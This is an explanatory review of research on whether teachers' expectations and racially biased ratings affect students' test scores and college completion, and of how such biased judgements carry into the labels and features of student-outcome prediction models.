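Jussim and Harber made an exception for students from stigmatised groups, among whom they thought powerful self-fulfilling prophecies might occur. Jussim reports unusually large effects among students stigmatised because of race, class or low achievement, but is less sure of this conclusion because fewer studies have tested it. Some of those studies found that expectations mostly helped students, and others found that they mostly harmed them.

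Timmermans, Rubie-Davies and Rjosk (2018), in *Pygmalion's 50th anniversary*, cite studies that found stronger effects of teachers' expectations among low achievers, students from poor families and ethnic minority students. *The Role of Teachers' Expectations* describes one of these studies, in which McKown and Weinstein found that African American children's math and reading scores were more sensitive to teachers' expectations than White children's. Children from a group with a reputation for doing badly may be more likely to believe a teacher's doubts, because the doubts seem to confirm that reputation.

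Hill and Jones had far more data and did not find this pattern. A rating one level higher raised Black students' scores by 0.059 standard deviations and White students' by 0.069, a difference that chance could easily produce. The effect was about the same for poor and better-off students and, if anything, slightly larger for high achievers than for low achievers. However, their result concerns teachers who are optimistic about students in general. A Black student who sees the teacher encourage everyone else may react more strongly than a student whose teacher is pessimistic about the whole class.

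These estimates allow a rough calculation of how much racial bias in North Carolina teachers' ratings could lower Black students' scores. Rangel and Shi found that new teachers rated Black students 0.06 levels below White classmates with equal scores. If that whole gap were bias, it would lower Black students' scores by less than 0.005 standard deviations. Even the raw gap of 0.457 levels, most of which reflects real differences in achievement, would lower them by only about 0.03. The estimate for students who kept the same teacher is larger but very uncertain, and using it would raise these figures to about 0.01 and 0.08. Bias in these ratings therefore probably explains little of the gap in test scores, unless being singled out does much more damage than having a pessimistic teacher.

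Expectations also don't seem to explain why students score higher on tests when their teacher is of the same race. In North Carolina the gain was only 0.007 standard deviations, and adjusting for expectations barely changed it. Hill and Jones suggest that a same-race teacher helps only when the teacher also has high expectations, but their estimate of this interaction is too imprecise to support the claim.

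### Large differences between teachers

An average effect can hide a few teachers who do a lot of harm or good. In *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (2025), Rubie-Davies and Hattie argue that researchers have missed large effects by treating all teachers alike. They reviewed 22 works and found an average difference of 0.87 standard deviations between contrasting types of teacher, about eight times the average effect in Raudenbush's review.

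The 22 works come from three research programmes. In one, Elisha Babad divides teachers by how susceptible they are to stereotypes. In an early experiment, psychology students scored drawings attributed to a child of European or Moroccan background, and some gave higher scores when the child was supposedly European. Babad later used this kind of test to identify biased and unbiased teachers, and concluded that expectations affected students only in the classrooms of highly biased teachers.

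In Rhona Weinstein's programme, students report how differently their teacher treats high and low achievers. Christine Rubie-Davies, who co-wrote the review, compares teachers who expect all their students to make large gains with teachers who expect little progress from anyone.

Weinstein's results are the most relevant to race. Weinstein and Clark McKown found that teachers ranked White and Asian American children just under one place higher in the class than African American and Latino children with identical records. In a study of 561 students, the two researchers examined how much teachers' expectations added to the prediction of end-of-year scores, after allowing for earlier achievement. The effect was 0.37 in reading and 0.40 in math in classes where students reported very unequal treatment, and close to zero in classes with more equal treatment. Teachers' expectations also contributed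 much more to racial gaps in achievement in the classes with very unequal treatment.

There is good evidence that teachers differ, but the average of 0.87 is a poor guide to how much students learn, because most of the comparisons behind it concern what teachers do or believe. For example, teachers with high expectations gave far more feedback to groups of students, a difference of 2.18 standard deviations, and thought better of their students' home lives, a difference of 1.06 standard deviations. Only about six of the individual comparisons that the review lists measure achievement.

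One of those six, a difference of 0.97 in reading progress, comes from nine teachers. Students of the three low-expectation teachers started the year well ahead of the other classes (4.20 compared with 3.25 on a seven-point scale) and finished slightly behind (4.28 compared with 4.54). Rubie-Davies identified high-expectation teachers partly by whether their expectations exceeded their students' scores at the start of the year. If a class happened to do badly on the first test, a teacher with sensible expectations would look optimistic, and the scores would probably recover whatever the teacher did. A later study of 31 teachers and 692 students is more convincing because the two groups started almost level. By the end of the year, students with high-expectation teachers were 0.36 ahead in reading.

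The review's rules also favoured established programmes. It required at least three articles from the same researcher on the same belief, which excluded independent tests by people who had published only one. These included a 2015 study by Friedrich and colleagues that found no benefit when teachers had high expectations of a whole class. Rubie-Davies and Hattie mention this result but call it an anomaly. They also discuss studies from Poland and Germany that did find benefits, so including the independent work might not have reversed their conclusion, but it would have given readers a better test of it.

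Rubie-Davies and Hattie acknowledge that many of the samples were small, that some studies reused the same data, and that some of Weinstein's earlier work did not adjust for prior achievement. They put more weight on the consistency of the three averages, which were 0.92, 0.85 and 0.87. But each average combines very different outcomes, so the similarity may be a coincidence. An experiment in New Zealand provides better support. Rubie-Davies and colleagues trained teachers to use the methods of high-expectation teachers, and the trained teachers' students benefited. But those methods include flexible grouping and clear goals, which could help students even if the teacher's expectations stayed the same.

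### Why effect sizes range from 0.1 to above 1

Reviews of this research report very different average effect sizes. Timmermans and colleagues list several, and the table adds two from Rubie-Davies and Hattie. Most are expressed as d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

| Review | Average effect | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal and Rubin, 1978 | 0.70 | Expectations in laboratories as well as schools |
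| Raudenbush, 1984 | 0.11 | Experiments that planted expectations |
| Jussim and Harber, 2005 | 0.1 to 0.2, as a correlation | Mainly ordinary classrooms |
| Hattie, 2009 | 0.43 | Other researchers' reviews |
| De Boer and colleagues, 2018 | 0.30 on achievement | Programmes to raise teachers' expectations |
| Hattie, 2023 | 0.58 | Nine earlier reviews |
| Rubie-Davies and Hattie, 2025 | 0.87 | Contrasts between types of teacher |

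Some of the disagreement is only about units. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a d of about 0.2, and 0.2 to about 0.4. The top of Jussim and Harber's range is therefore almost the same as Hattie's 2009 average, although they call their figure small. One of Weinstein's own studies found that expectations accounted for 2 to 3 percent of the variation in end-of-year achievement, or a correlation of roughly 0.14 to 0.17, which is well within the range Jussim considers typical.

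Comparing extreme groups also produces larger effect estimates. Suppose each standard deviation of teacher optimism raises scores by 0.1 standard deviations. The most optimistic tenth of teachers are, on average, about 3.5 standard deviations above the least optimistic tenth, so a study comparing those two groups would report an effect of 0.35. Both figures would be correct, but very few students will ever experience a change in teacher optimism as large as the one behind the second figure. Babad's studies used this kind of comparison, and one filmed 21 teachers selected from 123.

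Failing to control for prior achievement can inflate the estimated effect far more. Teachers expect more of students who already do well, and those students usually continue to do well, so an estimate that ignores earlier scores includes the effect of what students had already learned. In North Carolina, adjusting for the previous year's score alone cut the apparent effect by two-thirds. One earlier score isn't enough, because it measures skill imperfectly and teachers know things about their students that tests don't capture. Adjusting for earlier scores can also remove some of the real effect, if those scores were low partly because previous teachers had expected too little.

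## Do teachers' forecasts change who finishes college?

Teachers' expectations could affect who finishes college even if they barely change test scores, because finishing college also depends on ambition, course choices and encouragement. Papageorge and colleagues estimate that tenth-graders are more likely to earn a four-year degree if a teacher expects them to. There are good reasons to think their method overstates the effect, but none shows that the effect is zero.

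### Using one teacher's forecast as a control for the other's

Papageorge and colleagues used the 2002 survey's records of 6,060 students, each with one forecast from a math teacher and one from an English teacher. They counted a forecast as "yes" if the teacher expected the student to earn at least a four-year degree. About 64 percent of the forecasts were "yes", but only 45 percent of the students had a degree by 2012, eight years after they were due to leave high school.

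Students whose English teacher said "yes" were 48 percentage points more likely to earn a degree than those whose English teacher said "no". Much of that difference must come from what the teachers knew about the students. To remove it, the researchers fitted this equation:

degree = a × English teacher's forecast + b × math teacher's forecast + other controls + error

The forecasts and the degree each equal 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so a is the difference in graduation rates between students whose English teachers said "yes" and those whose English teachers said "no", given the same math teacher's forecast and the same values of the other controls. The math teacher's forecast stands in for things both teachers know, such as the student's ambition or trouble at home, even if the survey didn't record them. If the teachers' remaining disagreement is unrelated to the student's prospects, any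 link between it and graduation should be an effect of the forecast.

Students with a "yes" were more likely to earn a degree. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, as the researchers compared increasingly similar students.

| What the compared students have in common | "Yes" from English teacher | "Yes" from math teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 48 |
| The other teacher's forecast | 31 | 31 |
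| Also their teachers' race, sex and experience | 30 | 31 |
| Also family background, race and sex | 24 | 25 |
| Also ninth-grade grades | 15 | 16 |
| Also the school | 14 | 13 |

The last two estimates each have a margin of error of about 4 points. For Black students, the estimates are 17 points for English teachers, with a margin of about 16, and 11 points for math teachers, with a margin of about 14. The sample included only 610 Black students, too few to show whether forecasts affect them more or less than they affect White students.

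Optimistic teachers might simply be better teachers, so Papageorge and colleagues compared students who had the same pair of teachers. The estimates were 17 and 15 points. The drawback of this comparison is that it removes teachers' general optimism, which has nothing to do with the individual student, but leaves the cases in which a teacher singled a student out, perhaps for a good reason.

The students in the sample also had better prospects than most. In the full survey, about 30 percent earned a degree. In *Appendices for “Teacher Expectations Matter”*, Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang show how the sample shrank from 16,200 students to 6,060. The largest group dropped was the 5,340 students without forecasts from both teachers, many of them probably in remedial or special education. The researchers repeated the analysis with every student they could include and got almost the same results.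 But the final estimate requires all the controls, so it still used only the same 6,060 students.

### How much would a more confident teacher help?

Papageorge and colleagues treat the change from "no" to "yes" as a rise from zero to complete confidence that the student will graduate. Few teachers would change their minds that much. The researchers think a rise of 10 to 20 points in a teacher's confidence is more realistic, and multiplying by 0.14 gives an increase of 1.4 to 2.8 points in the student's chance of a degree. They compare this with an experiment in which smaller primary school classes raised college completion by 1.6 points.

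The conversion may understate the effect, because a teacher who says "yes" isn't certain and a teacher who says "no" hasn't ruled the student out. Suppose teachers who say "yes" are on average 80 percent confident that the student will finish college, and teachers who say "no" are 25 percent confident. The 14 points would then correspond to a 55-point difference in confidence, and a 20-point rise in confidence would add about 5 points. The survey didn't ask teachers how confident they were, so we can't tell which conversion is closer. The equation also adds the two teachers' effects together, so a student would gain about twice as much if both became more confident.

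If teachers' forecasts do affect graduation, they may do so partly by changing students' own plans. Two years later, students whose English teacher had said "yes" were 10 points more likely to expect a degree themselves, after adjusting for their tenth-grade expectations. The difference for math teachers was 8 points. Students with a "yes" also had higher grades in twelfth grade, and those with a "yes" from the math teacher did about half an hour more homework a week. These estimates use the same method as the main estimate, so they share its weaknesses.

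### Why random disagreement is not enough

Even if teachers disagree only by chance, this equation can show an effect where there is none. Suppose forecasts have no influence, and half the students have a 70 percent chance of graduating while the other half have a 20 percent chance. Each teacher predicts graduation for 80 percent of the stronger students and 20 percent of the weaker ones, and the two teachers make their mistakes independently.

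| The two forecasts | Share who are stronger students | Share who graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 94% | 67% |
| One "yes", one "no" | 50% | 45% |
| Both "no" | 6% | 23% |

A "yes" from one teacher goes with a graduation rate 22 percentage points higher, whatever the other teacher says. Each teacher is sometimes wrong, so a second "yes" is further evidence that the student is strong. The forecasts did not cause the difference. One teacher's forecast can fully control for what both teachers know only if it measures that knowledge without error. An unreliable test creates the same problem in studies of biased ratings.

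Controlling for grades and family background reduces the problem, but the researchers' own results suggest it is serious. Adding those controls cut the estimate from 31 points to about 15, whereas it would have changed nothing if the second forecast had captured everything relevant. Something the survey didn't record might have reduced the estimate further.

### Estimating the student's real chance

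Papageorge and colleagues also built a model that treats forecasts as imperfect measurements. In its simplest form, it is:

outcome = real chance + a × English teacher's bias + b × math teacher's bias + chance events

bias = forecast − real chance

The real chance is the student's chance of graduating if neither teacher's forecast is biased. Suppose it is 50 percent, the English teacher's forecast is 70 percent and the math teacher's is 60 percent. If a is 0.14 and b is 0.13, the student's chance rises to 50 + 0.14 × 20 + 0.13 × 10, or about 54 percent. The researchers' main version of the model uses a curve instead of a straight line, which keeps every student's chance between 0 and 100 percent.

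The researchers infer the real chance from several imperfect signs: the two forecasts, ninth-grade grades, and scores on the survey's math and reading tests. Neither students nor teachers learned the scores. This method handles error better than the first equation because it doesn't treat any one sign as exact. For White students, the estimated effect of changing a forecast from "no" to "yes" is 18 points for English teachers and 20 for math teachers. For Black students, it is 14 points for English teachers and 7 for math teachers, and the 7 could be due to chance.

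The appendix includes a simpler version without the test scores, in which forecasts and outcomes are both in years of schooling. It assumes that English and math teachers respond equally to a student's real prospects and have equal influence. If one subject's teachers then make larger random errors, and errors affect students, those teachers' forecasts will vary more closely with outcomes. The researchers can therefore calculate:

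effect = difference between the forecasts' covariances with the outcome ÷ difference between their variances

Covariance measures how much two quantities move together, and variance measures how widely one quantity is spread. The formula estimates that each extra year a teacher expects adds 0.22 years of schooling, with a margin of error of about 0.12. But this estimate depends on the small difference between the standard deviations of English teachers' forecasts (2.23 years) and math teachers' forecasts (2.09 years). If English teachers were slightly more responsive than math teachers to students' real prospects, the formula would give the wrong answer.

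The main version has a different weakness because it summarizes each student's prospects using only grades and a single hidden factor, which the test scores help to measure. A student's persistence, or a family's willingness to pay for college, could raise the chance of graduating without showing up much in either. If both teachers noticed it and predicted a degree, the model would misclassify their knowledge as bias and the degree as an effect of that bias.

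There is some sign of this in the appendix. When Papageorge and colleagues allowed the two teachers' errors to be related, they found a correlation of 0.43 for White students and 0.44 for Black students. They interpret this as two teachers making similar mistakes about the same student, but it could equally reflect knowledge that both teachers had and the tests missed. The estimated effect of forecasts barely changed, but this is only mildly reassuring because this version of the model still assumes that whatever the teachers' errors have in common does not itself affect graduation.

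### Did one teacher know something the other didn't?

A teacher might also have private knowledge, for example of a talent or a learning disability. Papageorge and colleagues looked for signs of this in the survey.

There is little evidence that teachers disagreed about students because of talent in one subject. A gap of 10 points between a student's math and reading scores, about one standard deviation, made disagreement only 2 percentage points more likely, which chance could explain. English and math teachers' forecasts also rose about equally steeply with scores in either subject. Bullying, fights, taking part in a science fair and a parent's suspicion of a learning disability didn't predict disagreement either.

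These checks cover only what the survey recorded, and most test whether the teachers disagreed, not which was more optimistic. It would be more informative to test whether the teacher with more favorable information about the student was usually the more optimistic one.

How attentive each teacher thought the student was did predict disagreement. Adding some of these perceptions to the main equation didn't change the estimates. The researchers then used the perceptions as instrumental variables, predicting each forecast from whether the student seemed passive or attentive in that class and whether the student enjoyed the subject. This gave estimates of 22 points for English teachers and 21 for math teachers, with margins of about 12.

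*Teacher expectations influence student educational outcomes* (2016), a summary of an early version of the research by the Institute of Labor Economics (IZA), gives the reasoning behind this. A student's usual level of passivity may affect attainment, but a temporary change in one class should not. But a teacher who calls a student passive may be describing a whole semester. A student who stops trying in math for that long could fail the course, and that could affect college whatever the teacher expects.

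The other instrument was each teacher's average forecast for other students in the survey, used as a measure of general optimism. In the researchers' appendix, this average has a strongly negative relationship with the teacher's forecast for the student in question, although the relationship should be positive.

The likely reason is that the average forecast for a teacher's other students partly reflects the student's own forecast in reverse. Suppose a teacher says "yes" for three of their five students in the survey. Leaving out a student with a "yes" makes the average for the other four 50 percent, while leaving out a student with a "no" makes it 75 percent. Among students with the same pair of teachers, this instrument gave 17 and 13 points, almost the same as the ordinary method's 17 and 15. We would expect that if the instrument mostly reproduced the original forecast, so it isn't an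 independent check.

The survey also doesn't allow a check like Hill and Jones's test with next year's teacher. Most of the problems described here would make the effect on graduation look too large. The estimate of 13 to 14 points is therefore more likely to overstate than understate the effect of changing one teacher's forecast from "no" to "yes".

### Later studies

*The Power of Expectations in District and Charter Schools* (Gershenson, 2022) used the same survey and method to compare ordinary public schools with charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. In both, having a math teacher who expected a student to finish college raised that student's chance of a degree by about 17 percentage points. Gershenson calculates that a 25-point increase in a teacher's confidence would raise the chance by about 4.2 points. The effect may be similar in both kinds of school,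 but only about 500 students in the study's two surveys attended charter schools. Because Gershenson reused the 2002 data, the study can't show whether the original result would hold for other students.

The next federal survey, which began in 2009, can't show this either, because it didn't ask teachers about individual students. It asked ninth-graders whether their math teacher thought every student could be successful. No published study seems to have repeated the two-teacher estimate for college completion with a newer group of American students.

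The closest newer evidence is about outcomes before college. Orellana (2022), in *Teacher Mis-Assessments and High School Outcomes*, studied ninth-graders in North Carolina whose teachers tended to rate students above what their test scores implied. Having such a teacher raised grades and college expectations among girls and non-White students. Scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam, rose for Black and Hispanic students but fell for Asian students. These results suggest that generous judgements can help some students, but they don't show whether more of them finished college.

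In some countries a teacher's judgement affects attainment much more directly. Dutch primary school teachers recommend a type of secondary school for each child at about age 12, and the recommendation is binding. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (Van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen, 2024) reports that roughly 70 percent of students are still on the same track four years into secondary school, and that only the highest tracks give access to university. A low recommendation can limit a child's education even if the child never loses confidence.

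### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

Because the model estimates each student's real chance of finishing college, Papageorge and colleagues could compare both teachers' forecasts for a Black student with that estimate. Comparing the two forecasts only with each other couldn't show which teacher was wrong.

In the study, teachers of every group were too optimistic on average. White math teachers were less optimistic about Black students than about White students, while Black math teachers were more optimistic about Black students. As a result, forecasts for Black students were closer to the students' real chances when they came from White math teachers than from Black math teachers. English teachers differed much less. Their average bias was similar for Black and White students, and only slightly larger when a Black teacher judged a Black student.

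Bias was also distributed differently among Black and White students, which the averages don't show. Black students were more likely than White students to get a forecast with almost no bias, usually because the teacher correctly expected that a student with very poor prospects wouldn't finish. They were also more likely to get an extremely optimistic forecast, where the teacher expected a degree although the student's actual chance was close to zero. White students more often had a bias of 10 to 70 percentage points, meaning their teachers expected them to finish when their actual chance was between 30 and 90 percent. The researchers describe these students as getting the "benefit of the doubt".

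White teachers expected less of Black students than of comparable White students when the students had good prospects, but more when they had poor prospects. So if White teachers judged both groups by the same standard, some Black students would face lower expectations than they do now.

These results depend on few Black teachers, since only about 100 of the Black students had a Black math teacher and about 120 had a Black English teacher. In the model, having a math teacher of another race makes a "yes" 27 percentage points less likely for a Black student, with a margin of about 14 points. The simpler comparison of two teachers gave an estimate of 15 points.

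The finding that all teachers were too optimistic is also less certain than it looks, because the model compares a probability with a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a teacher has 100 students who each have a 60 percent chance of earning a degree. If asked how far each student will probably go, the teacher should predict a degree for all 100. Only about 60 will graduate, so the teacher will appear about 40 points too optimistic despite choosing the likelier outcome for every student.

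Something like this may explain much of the gap between the 64 percent of forecasts that were "yes" and the 45 percent of students who graduated. Given the 48-point difference in graduation rates, those figures imply that about 62 percent of students with a "yes" earned a degree, compared with 14 percent of those with a "no". So in both groups, teachers usually chose the outcome that happened. This problem has less effect on the evidence that White teachers treated similar Black and White students differently, because all the teachers answered the same question.

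### Accuracy or optimism?

Jussim and Harber stress how accurate teachers' expectations are, but Papageorge and colleagues argue that accurate expectations can put students at a disadvantage if teachers are accurate about only one group. Suppose a Black student and a White student each have a 60 percent chance of finishing college, and two teachers both put the White student's chance at 80 percent and the Black student's at 60. If the two teachers' expectations have effects of 0.14 and 0.13, the White student's chance rises to about 65 percent and the Black student's stays at 60. The teachers have created a gap of about 5 points without underestimating the Black student.

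The argument works only if raising a forecast above the truth helps as much as correcting one that is too low. The simple equation assumes this by multiplying every point of bias by the same number. A teacher who wrongly thinks a student can't finish college may withhold useful advice, and correcting that mistake could help the student a great deal. Raising a realistic forecast to a flattering one might help less.

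Too much optimism could also do harm, for example by persuading students to start a degree they won't finish. Papageorge and colleagues found the opposite. Students with a "yes" were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to enrol in college and leave without a degree, and also less likely never to enrol. Gershenson calls excessive optimism "mostly harmless". But if students with a "yes" were stronger in ways the survey missed, they would have dropped out less anyway, which could hide some harm. Even if students did better on average, a minority may have left with debts and no degree.

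Asim and colleagues note that high expectations might also discourage students if the expectations seem unrealistic or students lack support, although their own experiment suggested the opposite.

Schools disagree in practice about how much optimism is reasonable. Gershenson found that teachers' forecasts were right about 71 percent of the time overall, but the mistakes differed between types of school:

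| Type of school | Eventual graduates whose teacher had said "no" | Non-graduates whose teacher had said "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public | About 15% | About 35% |
| Private | Under 10% | Over 60% |

Private school teachers rarely underestimated students who went on to graduate from college, but they expected a degree from most of the students who never got one. If optimism helps students and does no harm, overestimating them is better than underestimating them. If schools use forecasts to decide who needs extra help, overestimating is worse, because a student whose teachers are sure of success may not get any help.

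Teachers may be able to avoid the choice. Students never saw the forecasts their teachers gave in the survey, so the forecasts could have affected them only through how the teachers behaved. A teacher could privately judge a student's chances accurately and still encourage the student, set hard work and help with applications.

### How much of the racial gap in degrees do forecasts explain?

Papageorge and colleagues used their model to simulate what would happen to the 20-point gap in degree completion between White and Black students if Black students' circumstances changed one step at a time. They assumed that all students had White teachers.

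Giving Black students the same ninth-grade grades and underlying prospects as White students closed much of the gap. Then having teachers form forecasts for both groups in the same way narrowed it only slightly more. The rest disappeared when grades and forecasts also had the same effect on both groups' chances. That last part may reflect differences in school quality, but it depends on imprecise estimates for 610 Black students.

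A rough calculation also suggests that teachers' forecasts account for only a small share of the gap in college completion between Black and White students. If both of a Black student's teachers are of another race, each is about 9 points less likely than a Black teacher to expect the student to finish college. Multiplying by the estimated effects of 0.14 and 0.13 lowers the student's chance of finishing by about 2.4 points, or an eighth of the gap. Removing the entire difference in forecasts between Black and White students, which was 19 points for English teachers and 22 for math teachers, would raise Black students' completion rate by about 5.5 points. But this would require teachers to expect equal success from groups whose real chances at that age differ widely. Both figures would be smaller if the estimated effect of forecasts is too high.

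According to IZA, the early version of the research also simulated hiring more Black teachers and removing White teachers' bias. Neither change had a particularly large effect on college completion, and the researchers concluded that help earlier in life was crucial.

Most of the gap exists by tenth grade, but earlier teachers may have contributed to it. The simulations treat ninth-grade grades and the student's real chance of finishing college as starting conditions, and both could already reflect what teachers expected in the previous nine years. A survey that began in tenth grade can measure only the additional effect of two teachers in one year.

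## How teachers' bias enters the data a prediction model learns from

If schools record teachers' judgements, developers may later use them to train a model that predicts student outcomes. A biased rating or grade can become one of the model's features or the label it is trained to predict. The model can learn to correct for bias in a feature if the label is accurate. Bias in the label will usually carry over into the model's predictions, because training treats the label as the correct answer.

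### Features, labels and degree completion

The hypothetical district that wanted to coach tenth-graders used teachers' effort ratings as a feature and degree completion as the label. If its teachers underrated Black students' effort, Black students rated 3 may have completed degrees as often as White students rated 4. A model given each student's race can learn to treat those two ratings as equivalent.

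Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, make the same argument about criminal records. Black Americans who commit drug crimes are more likely to be arrested than White Americans who commit the same crimes. A model that predicts violent crime and includes the defendant's race as an input can learn to give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants. This adjustment works only if the label, the outcome the model is trained to predict, is accurate, and Corbett-Davies and Goel think label bias may be the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

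If the district instead used a label available sooner, such as a grade, a referral for bad behaviour or a recommendation for an advanced course, the model would repeat any racial bias in those judgements. Adding more years of records wouldn't fix this, because they would contain the same bias.

Degree completion is different again, because it is an event and not a teacher's opinion. But if low expectations kept some students from graduating, the label accurately records an outcome that bias helped to cause. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar problem historical bias. For example, people may default on loans more often because discrimination has kept them out of good jobs. The lender's records are correct, but they don't show who would have repaid without that discrimination.

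### An illustration with numbers

Suppose teachers estimate each student's chance of earning a degree, and they are right about White students but put every Black student's chance 9 percentage points too low. The 9 points come from comparing two teachers of the same Black student. That comparison couldn't show which teacher was wrong, so treating the whole difference as error is an assumption. Suppose also that 0.14 of the error passes into the outcome, as Papageorge and colleagues estimate.

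In a hypothetical example, a Black student and a White student would each have a 60 percent chance of completing a degree if nobody misjudged them. Their teacher puts the White student's chance at 60 percent and the Black student's at 51 percent. Each point of underestimation lowers a student's chance by 0.14 points, so the 9-point error lowers the Black student's chance by about 1.3 points, to 58.7 percent. The error therefore shifts the forecast by 9 points but the completion label by only 1.3.

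If the forecast is the feature and degree completion is the label, the model will find that 58.7 percent of Black students with a forecast of 51 graduate, compared with 51 percent of White students with the same forecast. If it knows each student's race, it will learn this equation, in which "Black" equals 1 for a Black student and 0 for a White one:

prediction = forecast + 7.7 × Black

The 7.7-point adjustment corrects the bias in the forecast. It is the forecast's 9-point error minus the 1.3 points by which that error lowered the outcome.

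Now suppose the feature is an accurate measure of each student's chance, and the label is the teacher's biased forecast. Both students have a feature value of 60, but their labels are 60 and 51. The model learns to copy the bias:

prediction = accurate measure − 9 × Black

The table adds two more combinations. The last column compares the prediction with the chance a Black student would have had if nobody had misjudged them.

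| Feature | Label | Model's adjustment for Black students | Error in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased forecast | Degree completion | +7.7 points | 1.3 points too low |
| Accurate measure | Degree completion | −1.3 points | 1.3 points too low |
| Accurate measure | Biased forecast | −9 points | 9 points too low |
| Biased forecast | Another forecast with the same bias | None | 9 points too low |

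In this simple case, the final error depends only on the label. The last row is the easiest to misread, because a developer looking for racial bias in the model would find no adjustment for race, yet every Black student's prediction would be 9 points too low.

### Other causes can reverse the sign

Real forecasts contain random errors as well as bias. If Black students have weaker prospects on average, these random errors mean that they will also tend to have weaker prospects than White students with the same forecast, as happens with unreliable tests. This lowers the model's adjustment for Black students, while bias against them in the forecasts raises it. Anything else that affects graduation and isn't among the features, such as money for tuition, can also change the adjustment.

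A rough calculation with the 2002 survey shows how much this can matter. The gap between White and Black students was 21 points in teachers' expectations and 20 points in actual degrees. Students whose teacher said "yes" were 48 points more likely to graduate than those whose teacher said "no". In a model with only this forecast and race, the forecast would account for 0.48 × 21, or about 10 points, of the gap in degrees. The model would subtract the other 10 points from Black students' predictions, whereas in the illustration it added 7.7.

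Part of the reason may be that "yes" covers students with different prospects. Papageorge and colleagues report that fewer than 60 percent of the students whom teachers expected to stop at a four-year degree earned one. Among those whom teachers expected to earn a higher degree as well, 80 to 85 percent finished at least four years of college. If Black students with a "yes" were more often in the first group, they would graduate less often than White students with a "yes", even if every teacher was fair.

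A developer therefore has to measure the adjustment in the district's own data. The sign of the adjustment doesn't show whether the teachers were biased, because it can be negative even when teachers are biased against Black students, and positive for reasons other than bias.

### When teachers decide whose outcomes exist

Teachers can also affect the data by deciding who gets a chance to succeed. If only recommended students may take an advanced course, the school has course results only for them. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, study this problem mainly through police searches, since police learn whether someone is carrying contraband only by searching them.

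Suppose a group of students have identical records, but their chances of passing the course range evenly from 40 to 80 percent for reasons that only the teacher can see. Teachers recommend White students whose chance is at least 50 percent, but require 60 percent from Black students. The average chance is 60 percent in both groups. A model that knows race would make very different predictions depending on the label:

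| Label | Prediction for White students | Prediction for Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the course, using recommended students only | 65% | 70% |
| Teacher recommended the student | 75% | 50% |
| Passed the course, counting everyone not recommended as a failure | 49% | 35% |

With the first label, the model favours Black students because those who got into the course had to be stronger. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and prove that in their theoretical model it grows as the decision-maker becomes more biased. With the other two labels, the model copies the teachers' bias. The researchers found the same pattern when they simulated different levels of police bias using records of searches in New York.

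Bias reversal doesn't make the predictions accurate. In this example, the model overestimates both groups, and overestimates Black students more. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the outcome is free of bias. If the teacher of the advanced course marked Black students too harshly, their advantage in the model's predictions could shrink or disappear.

### Why accuracy checks miss label bias

Developers usually test a model by withholding some records from training and comparing its predictions with the labels in those records. If the labels are a biased teacher's judgements, the withheld labels contain the same bias as the training labels. In the illustration, the model that subtracts 9 points for Black students would match the teachers' forecasts perfectly. A model that correctly gave both students a 60 percent chance would appear to overestimate the Black student's chance by 9 points,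 so the test would lead the developers to choose the biased model.

Testing the model separately for each race doesn't solve the problem. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that many common measures of fairness assume the labels are true. For example, calibration requires that, in every group, about 60 percent of the students given a 60 percent chance of success do succeed. Researchers often acknowledge that labels may be biased, but they rarely measure the bias.

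A medical example in Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues' *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows that giving a model race and ethnicity isn't enough to correct for errors in its label. The label was an imperfect record of who had a disease. Compared with a better label that included blood tests, the model's risk scores were too low for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

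Trying to make a model fairer can do harm if the labels are biased. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, showed this mathematically and in experiments for rules that require a model to perform equally well for different groups. In the illustration, a developer who started with the correct model and tried to calibrate it for Black students would lower its predictions for them by 9 points.

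Accuracy checks can also mislead developers about which features to use. Suppose a district wants to predict misbehaviour and uses teachers' disciplinary referrals as the label. Two students each have three past referrals, but one attends a school where teachers refer students for trivial offences. That student has probably behaved better, yet is more likely to get another referral. If strict schools don't otherwise have worse-behaved students, adding the school as a feature will improve the model's predictions of referrals but worsen its predictions of behaviour.

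Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, use a similar example about arrests and policing to derive a general rule. Developers should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on all the other features, it is positively related to the label but negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. To apply this rule, they need to know or assume something about the true outcome. If the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features, adding features generally helps.

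The same researchers tested this on health data that used medical costs as a label for medical need. White patients tend to incur higher costs than equally sick Black patients, partly because they have better access to care. The researchers compared a model with 150 features, including past costs and patients' race, sex and age, with a simpler 128-feature model that left these out. The simpler model identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the number of places in the care programme. It also selected more Black patients for the programme.

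Even a weak label bias can have a large effect if a school applies a cut-off to a model's predictions. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative before training. The models then correctly identified noticeably fewer of the group's real positives, a larger effect than having too few members of the group in the data. The effect can be this large because biased labels can push a whole type of student below the cut-off. If 60 percent of a certain type of student would succeed, and biased labels turn a fifth of those successes into failures, the model will predict a 48 percent chance of success for each of them. A school that helps only students above 50 percent would then reject them all.

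Some researchers look for biased labels without having more accurate ones to compare them with. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) studies images in which people have outlined an object, such as a skin lesion. The researchers train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the labels for the rest, and flag labels that differ from its confident predictions. They check whether the flagged labels are concentrated in one group and err in the same direction.

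A district could use a similar method to look for Black students with strong records whom teachers had not recommended. This would probably work best if only some of the teachers were biased. If all of them were equally biased and the data revealed which students were Black, the model would learn the bias and its predictions would match the teachers' recommendations. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the flagged labels may reflect the model's own errors. Their method for correcting the bias also depends on identifying a group whose labels are cleaner. Developers can choose the group or have the program select the one whose labels the model fits best early in training, but those labels may be easier to predict rather than cleaner.

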